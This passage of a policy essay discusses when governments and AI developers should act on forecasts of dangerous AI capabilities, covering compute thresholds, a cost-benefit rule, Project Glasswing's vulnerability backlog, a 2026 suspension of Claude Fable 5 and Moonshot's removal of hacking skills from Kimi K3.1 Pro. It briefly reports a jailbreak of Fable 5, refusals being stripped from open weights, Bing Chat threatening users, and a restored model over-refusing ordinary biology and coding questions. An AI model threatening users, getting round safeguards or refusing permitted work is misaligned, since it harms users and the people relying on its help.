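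The newer document states explicitly that OpenAI has, as a precaution, treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, "even in the absence of direct evidence". OpenAI also records foreseeable conditions that might invalidate its justification for accepting a risk. A finding based on limited capability should include such conditions, ideally with a test result that would trigger a new assessment.

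In NIST's draft guidance, anticipating misuse is the first step, before measuring it. Developers are supposed to estimate what a planned model will be able to do before they build it, for example by comparing it with existing models. Since the guidance is voluntary, it matters here mainly as evidence that American officials considered such estimates a normal part of managing misuse.

### Computing power as a forecast

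The EU and California also use a much simpler forecast, based on the amount of computing used in training. The AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, and SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶. A developer knows roughly how much computing a training run will use before anyone can test the result, so these thresholds can identify a potentially dangerous model before it exists.

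Legal duties can also begin that early. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the EU threshold or learning that it will be met. California's definition of a frontier developer includes one that has started training a model and intends to use enough computing power to meet the state's threshold. Neither rule requires evidence that the model can do anything harmful. They imply only that models trained at this scale will be capable enough to deserve closer attention.

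If the largest training runs tripled in size every year, they would pass California's computing-power threshold about two years after Europe's, a gap as long as the whole period a near-term assessment covers. Developers can argue to the European Commission that a model above its threshold is not dangerous enough for the stricter rules, and the Commission can apply those rules to a model below it. These exceptions are useful because computing power is only a rough guide to ability.

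A fixed threshold also becomes less accurate as training methods improve. If efficiency triples every year, as in Anthropic's illustration, an ability that required 10²⁵ calculations in 2023 would require about 3.7 × 10²³ in 2026, far too few to trigger the EU's presumption. The training total also leaves out the computing used to run a finished model, which made a large difference in AISI's hacking tests.

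## What each kind of error costs

Few of these frameworks and laws specify how probable a danger must be to justify a precaution. The threshold depends on the precaution, since a software update that takes an afternoon needs much less justification than a ban on publishing models. It also depends on how long the precaution takes to put in place.

### A rule for when to start

Suppose an agency is considering a protective measure against an attack that no AI system can carry out yet. It can start now or wait until some system has demonstrated the ability. Let p be the chance that, if it waits, the attack will come before the measure is ready. L is the loss if nobody has prepared, f is the share of that loss the measure would prevent, and C is the measure's cost. The agency should start now if

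p × f × L > C

If the measure costs £1 million and would halve a £20 million loss, the break-even chance is 1 ÷ (0.5 × 20), or 10%. An agency that puts p at 15% should therefore start early, even though it expects that doing so will probably prove unnecessary. An unnecessary measure wastes £1 million, while failing to take a needed one loses £9 million, the £10 million it would have saved minus its cost.

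The break-even chance changes a lot with the details.

| Change to the example | Break-even chance |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| The measure also stops ordinary attacks, which repays half its cost | 5% |
| Earlier false alarms mean that only half as many people comply, so f falls to 0.25 | 20% |
| Harm to defenders and researchers raises the full cost to £6 million | 60% |

A strict demonstrated-only rule sets p to zero. The left-hand side is then zero, so the agency should never start early, even if the measure costs £1 and the loss would be £20 billion. Few defenders of the rule believe p is zero, but a planner whose assessment leaves the attack out has no other figure to use.

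Sometimes p really is close to zero, because it depends on lead time as well as on AI progress. In 2026, AI-assisted attacks started to rise about five months after a public product had solved hacking challenges that defeated novices with chatbots. A measure that takes a month could have waited for that demonstration. An 18-month equipment replacement could not, so for slow measures p is close to the chance that attackers will get the ability at all during the period. The forecaster at the imaginary cyber agency put the chance of crossing its danger threshold within two years at 80%. (Even a replacement that started at once would probably finish too late to stop the first attacks, which lowers f.)

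Waiting can also be right when new information is coming soon. Suppose p is 15% and the agency expects test results next month. The results have a 30% chance of raising p to 43% and a 70% chance of lowering it to 3%. Starting now has an expected net benefit of £0.5 million. If the agency waits and starts only if p rises, the expected net benefit is 30% of £3.3 million, or about £1 million. It should wait, unless a month's delay would make the measure much less useful.

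The rule is least helpful for very large losses. If an epidemic would cost £1 trillion and a £1 million measure would halve the damage, the break-even chance is one in 500,000. Nobody can reliably distinguish that from one in 50 million, and thousands of other measures would pass the same test. An agency would do better to compare measures with each other, within a fixed budget, than to ask whether each one passes.

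### The cost of starting late

The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview provides some of the best figures on how long it takes to fix software. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations instead of the public, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, agreed that the software industry needed time to prepare.

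Fixing flaws soon became slower than finding them. By 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic had separately reported about 530 such flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had fixed 75. A fix took two weeks on average. Some maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

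Maintainers had fixed an even smaller share of flaws across all severities. Anthropic knew of fixes for 97 (6%) of the 1,596 flaws reported in 281 projects, according to figures quoted by Coopersmith (2026) in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. This was partly because many of the reports were only weeks old, and maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public.

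But progress was still slow almost five months into the project. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 26,153 findings and only 202 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes, which he could not reconcile with the ledger. Even the higher figure is only 1.6% of the findings. Most of the rest had not reached a maintainer, because people had to check each one first. A government that waited for a damaging attack before paying for more maintainers would have to hire them while the backlog was already growing.

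Many of the findings were less urgent than they first looked. Where Garrity could compare ratings, Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. This reduces L, the loss that early fixing could prevent, but there were so many flaws that fixing even half of them would be a lot of work.

Companies fixing their own code were much faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Other companies used a publicly available Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The shortage of volunteers' time seems to have slowed fixes more than the lack of access to the best model.

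Bruce Schneier takes a harsher view of the restricted release in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, calling it a "fantastic PR move" and rejecting the claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He also objects that Anthropic withheld the details outsiders would need to check its results. The Booz Allen test, in which an inexpensive harness closed the gap between Mythos and its rivals, supports him on Mythos's abilities, though in April AISI found Mythos Preview ahead on long attacks. If Schneier is right, the restriction kept less from both attackers and defenders than Anthropic believed.

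Anthropic had a reason to withhold details, because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. But withholding them delays the evidence for assessors who accept only public information. With a 90-day disclosure period, flaws that become public in August may have been found by a model in May. Anthropic calls disclosed flaws a "lagging indicator" of what models can do.

Laws take longer than software fixes. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the act came into force in August 2024, and the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models were due to begin in August 2026. Legislators who waited for a dangerous ability to appear before they started drafting could be several generations of models late. But a law drafted early can leave gaps. The 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them during the negotiations.

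### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic released a new model in two versions on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners, for defensive work.

Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using either version. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone, including the Americans the order did not cover.

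According to Fortune (2026), the administration acted because it feared hostile actors could "jailbreak" the models, or get around their safeguards. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order.

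Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in this result. But Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and had seen Amazon's findings, also described the prompts as support for defensive work, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). If Anthropic and Moussouris are right, the suspension kept almost nothing from attackers that they could not get elsewhere, so f in the decision rule was close to zero and no value of p could have justified the suspension.

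The government could have made a better case for the order than it did in public. Only safeguards separated Fable 5's users from the abilities of Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled people. A small gap in the safeguards could be an early sign of a large one. Anthropic thought somebody would probably eventually find a "universal" jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. A short pause to check for such a jailbreak would have been defensible, but it would have depended on a forecast about the safeguards, which the government did not publish.

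Nobody has measured how much the suspension harmed defenders. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised a letter against it that nearly 150 security leaders signed. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) quotes Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, who said that companies had been using Mythos to find flaws and test their defences, and that the restriction further reduced the already shrinking time to prepare.

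Some harms outlasted the 19 days. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding requests more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints that the restored model refused basic biology questions and was more restrictive about programming. Stamos feared that American companies would conclude they must not build models that do defensive security research.

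The order also left the government to choose who could use the best tools. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that around the same time, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, told Bloomberg Government that AI companies would end up competing for political favours. Small firms and foreign allies would probably do worst in that competition. Reuters' *US order cutting access to Anthropic’s AI models sparks criticism* (2026) found critics of the order among both supporters and opponents of AI regulation.

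A demonstrated ability triggered this overreaction, so restricting assessments to demonstrated capabilities would not have prevented it. The officials needed to ask whether the ability was new.

An overreaction can also damage the agency's credibility. If officials issue an exaggerated warning, as they did about the missile gap, fewer people may act on the next one even if it is correct, which would lower f.

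### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Governments and developers can suspend a model that runs on a company's own computers and restore it later. Nobody can do that with published weights, so an open-weight developer has to decide before release. In October 2026 Moonshot tried a compromise with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Moonshot found that the model was getting better at hacking as training continued, although nobody had intended it to. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the company traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning that followed. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

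It then tested versions with and without the cuts on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. A model received the program's source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
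| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. An attacker with several targets would hardly notice the difference. Defenders lost the same 9.5 percentage points, and some may need an open model because they cannot send private code to an outside company.

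Removing an ability is still a sensible approach for open models, because refusals give little protection. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not block exploit development when the British and American governments tested the model. Users can also strip refusals out of a downloaded model, whereas restoring a missing skill takes new data and more training. Restoring the skill may not be very hard either, and Moonshot's comparison does not include an attempt to do so.

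Moonshot's stated principle was that open weights should not extend the frontier of hacking ability, and it ranked K3.1 Pro below closed models that had been public for at least three months. It did not claim to have made the model safe. The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because closed models come with filters and monitoring, and their providers can ban users. K3.1 Pro also scored below DeepSeek's open model, which is a fairer baseline.

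### Marginal risk and the demand for evidence

Moonshot was applying a version of what researchers call marginal risk, the extra risk a technology adds to what people can already do without it. In 2024 Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed this as the test for open models. Under their proposal, an analyst identifies the threat, estimates its size without the model, assesses existing defences, and then looks for evidence that the model makes the threat worse. The analyst also considers how easily society could defend itself against any added risk. For several kinds of misuse, they found that existing research was not good enough to answer these questions.

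The test would have exposed the problem with the June suspension immediately, and it explains why election deepfakes did less damage than forecasters expected. Its weakness is that the baseline moves. If ten successive releases each make an attack 10% easier than the last, none adds much marginal risk, but together they make it 2.6 times as easy. K3.1 Pro looks harmless compared with DeepSeek's model but looks like a large step compared with Kimi K3. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available two years earlier, would show the cumulative increase. For a single release decision, though, the current alternatives are still the right comparison.

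In 2024, Bommasani and 16 co-authors applied similar thinking to policy as a whole, arguing that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy". They did not oppose preparing, and one of their milestones was a blueprint of policy responses to different conditions, which governments could write before those conditions arise.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a high standard of evidence can prevent the evidence from ever appearing. Companies choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Companies also have legal reasons not to write dangers down, because those records can become evidence against them in court. Some harms are harder to measure than others, so a rule based on existing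 evidence will neglect them.

A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* launched successfully nine times before it was destroyed on its tenth launch in 1986. Casper and colleagues describe how such a record reassures engineers, but nine successes are weak evidence of safety. Even if every launch had carried a 28% risk of disaster, there would have been a 5% chance of nine successes in a row.

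"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" distinguishes substantive regulation, which covers what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which covers how they work. Limited evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce evidence. The paper lists 15 such rules, including registering advanced models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By the paper's count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine, and Britain and the United States one each.

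Their comparison with the tobacco industry is less convincing. They quote a doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should not act without reasonably positive evidence, but the US Surgeon General had already concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer. The doctor was denying existing evidence rather than doubting a forecast. The ozone layer, which they also mention, is a better precedent. Chemists predicted in 1974 that gases used in spray cans would damage it, the United States banned most such sprays in 1978, and scientists did not report the hole over Antarctica until 1985. The early ban was comparatively easy because manufacturers had substitutes, so C was low.

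Casper and colleagues also point out that the 2024 article did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had industry ties. Readers should know about those ties, but they don't make the article's argument wrong, and companies that warn about their own models' power have commercial interests too. A better objection to Casper and colleagues is that paperwork alone protects nobody. Registering a model does not update a hospital's computers, so governments still have to decide when to spend money on defences.

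In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic AI risks, and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". SB 53, which relies mainly on the kind of transparency rules that Casper and colleagues favour, took effect 15 months later. The wait may have produced a better law, but it also meant 15 months without the reports such a law requires.

The two camps now disagree less. In 2025 Bommasani and a larger group argued in *Science* that policy should speed up the production of evidence, which is close to what Casper and colleagues wanted.

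### Resilience and the evidence dilemma

Narayanan and Kapoor avoid part of this argument by recommending resilience, which means making society better able to withstand attacks, whoever carries them out and whatever tools they use. They prefer this to keeping powerful models in a few hands, because such restrictions are hard to enforce, concentrate power and leave everyone exposed if they fail. Most resilience measures are useful even if AI progress stops. Better backups help against any ransomware, and a bank that calls customers back before a large transfer can stop a fraudster who imitates their voices with or without AI.

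They are also sceptical of probabilities. Casper and colleagues quote their view in *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that estimating the risk from artificial general intelligence is "not meaningful" because there are no past data to calibrate predictions. That is a reasonable objection to a precise figure for human extinction, but it applies much less to hacking over the next two years, where forecasters have years of scores and a growing record of attacks. An agency that refuses to give a number still has to decide whether to act. In the £1 million example, if it waits, it is acting as if p were below 10%.

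Building resilience also requires forecasts, because someone has to decide how much to build and when. The slow repair of open-source software suggests that defenders cannot always increase their efforts at short notice. Restrictions can give them some time, since open models have recently been four to seven months behind closed ones. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that the extra time helps little if nobody uses it, and the first weeks of Project Glasswing partly support them.

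Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" between entrenching a bad measure and waiting too long for proof. This fits a single large decision well, but governments usually choose among many measures, few of which are both slow to introduce and hard to undo. If a measure is quick to introduce and easy to reverse, a government can either wait or act without much risk. For many of the others, an expiry date, after which a rule lapses unless legislators renew it, makes entrenchment less likely.

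### How much evidence each measure needs

The table sorts some common measures by these properties. The entries are judgements about typical cases.

| Measure | Cost if unnecessary | Lead time | Can it be undone? | Evidence that could justify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install security updates and keep backups | Low | Hours to weeks | Mostly | Ordinary attacks are enough |
| Require incident reports and model registration | Low | A year or more for a new law | Yes | A plausible way for the harm to happen |
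| Replace old equipment or encryption | High, but partly repaid | 18 months to several years | No | A forecast above the break-even chance |
| Give a new model to defenders first | Moderate | Days | Yes | Tests that cannot rule out a dangerous ability |
| Delay publishing weights | Moderate | None | Yes | A forecast that defenders will soon be better prepared |
| Withdraw a model people already use | High | Hours | Yes, but customers lose time and trust | A demonstrated ability that other tools do not provide |
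| Ban open models above some level | Very high | Years | With difficulty | Demonstrated marginal harm and a forecast that it will grow |

Decisions to replace old equipment have to be based on forecasts, because waiting for a demonstrated capability would use up the time needed to replace it. The cost is easier to accept when the work has other benefits. Post-quantum encryption, for example, turned out to protect against weaknesses that AI found.

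Withdrawing a model needs stronger evidence partly because a withdrawal can happen quickly. A government that can order a suspension within hours gains little by acting on a vague suspicion, provided that someone is watching for real misuse. This reasoning fails for released weights, which nobody can recall once a problem is found. A developer deciding whether to release weights should therefore consider what users will be able to do with the model a year later, with better tools and prompts. A few months' delay does much less harm than a mistaken release, but a delay that keeps being renewed becomes a ban and should have to meet the standard for one.

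A ban on open models is the hardest case. It takes years to pass, so waiting for proof of harm could make it useless. But it would also take tools away from researchers and small companies, strengthen the few firms that sell closed models, and do little about weights already released or published in other countries. Even a confident forecast that models will become more capable would not be enough to justify a ban, because policymakers would also need to estimate how much harm the ban could still prevent.

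Slow measures often have a cheap first stage that governments can start on weaker evidence. Suppose that the first six months of an 18-month equipment replacement are for planning and choosing suppliers, and that this work costs £100,000 of the £1 million total. If the agency does this work now, it can finish the replacement 12 months after a demonstration instead of 18. With the same potential saving of £10 million, the early work is worthwhile if there is more than a 1% chance that those six months will determine whether the new equipment is ready in time.
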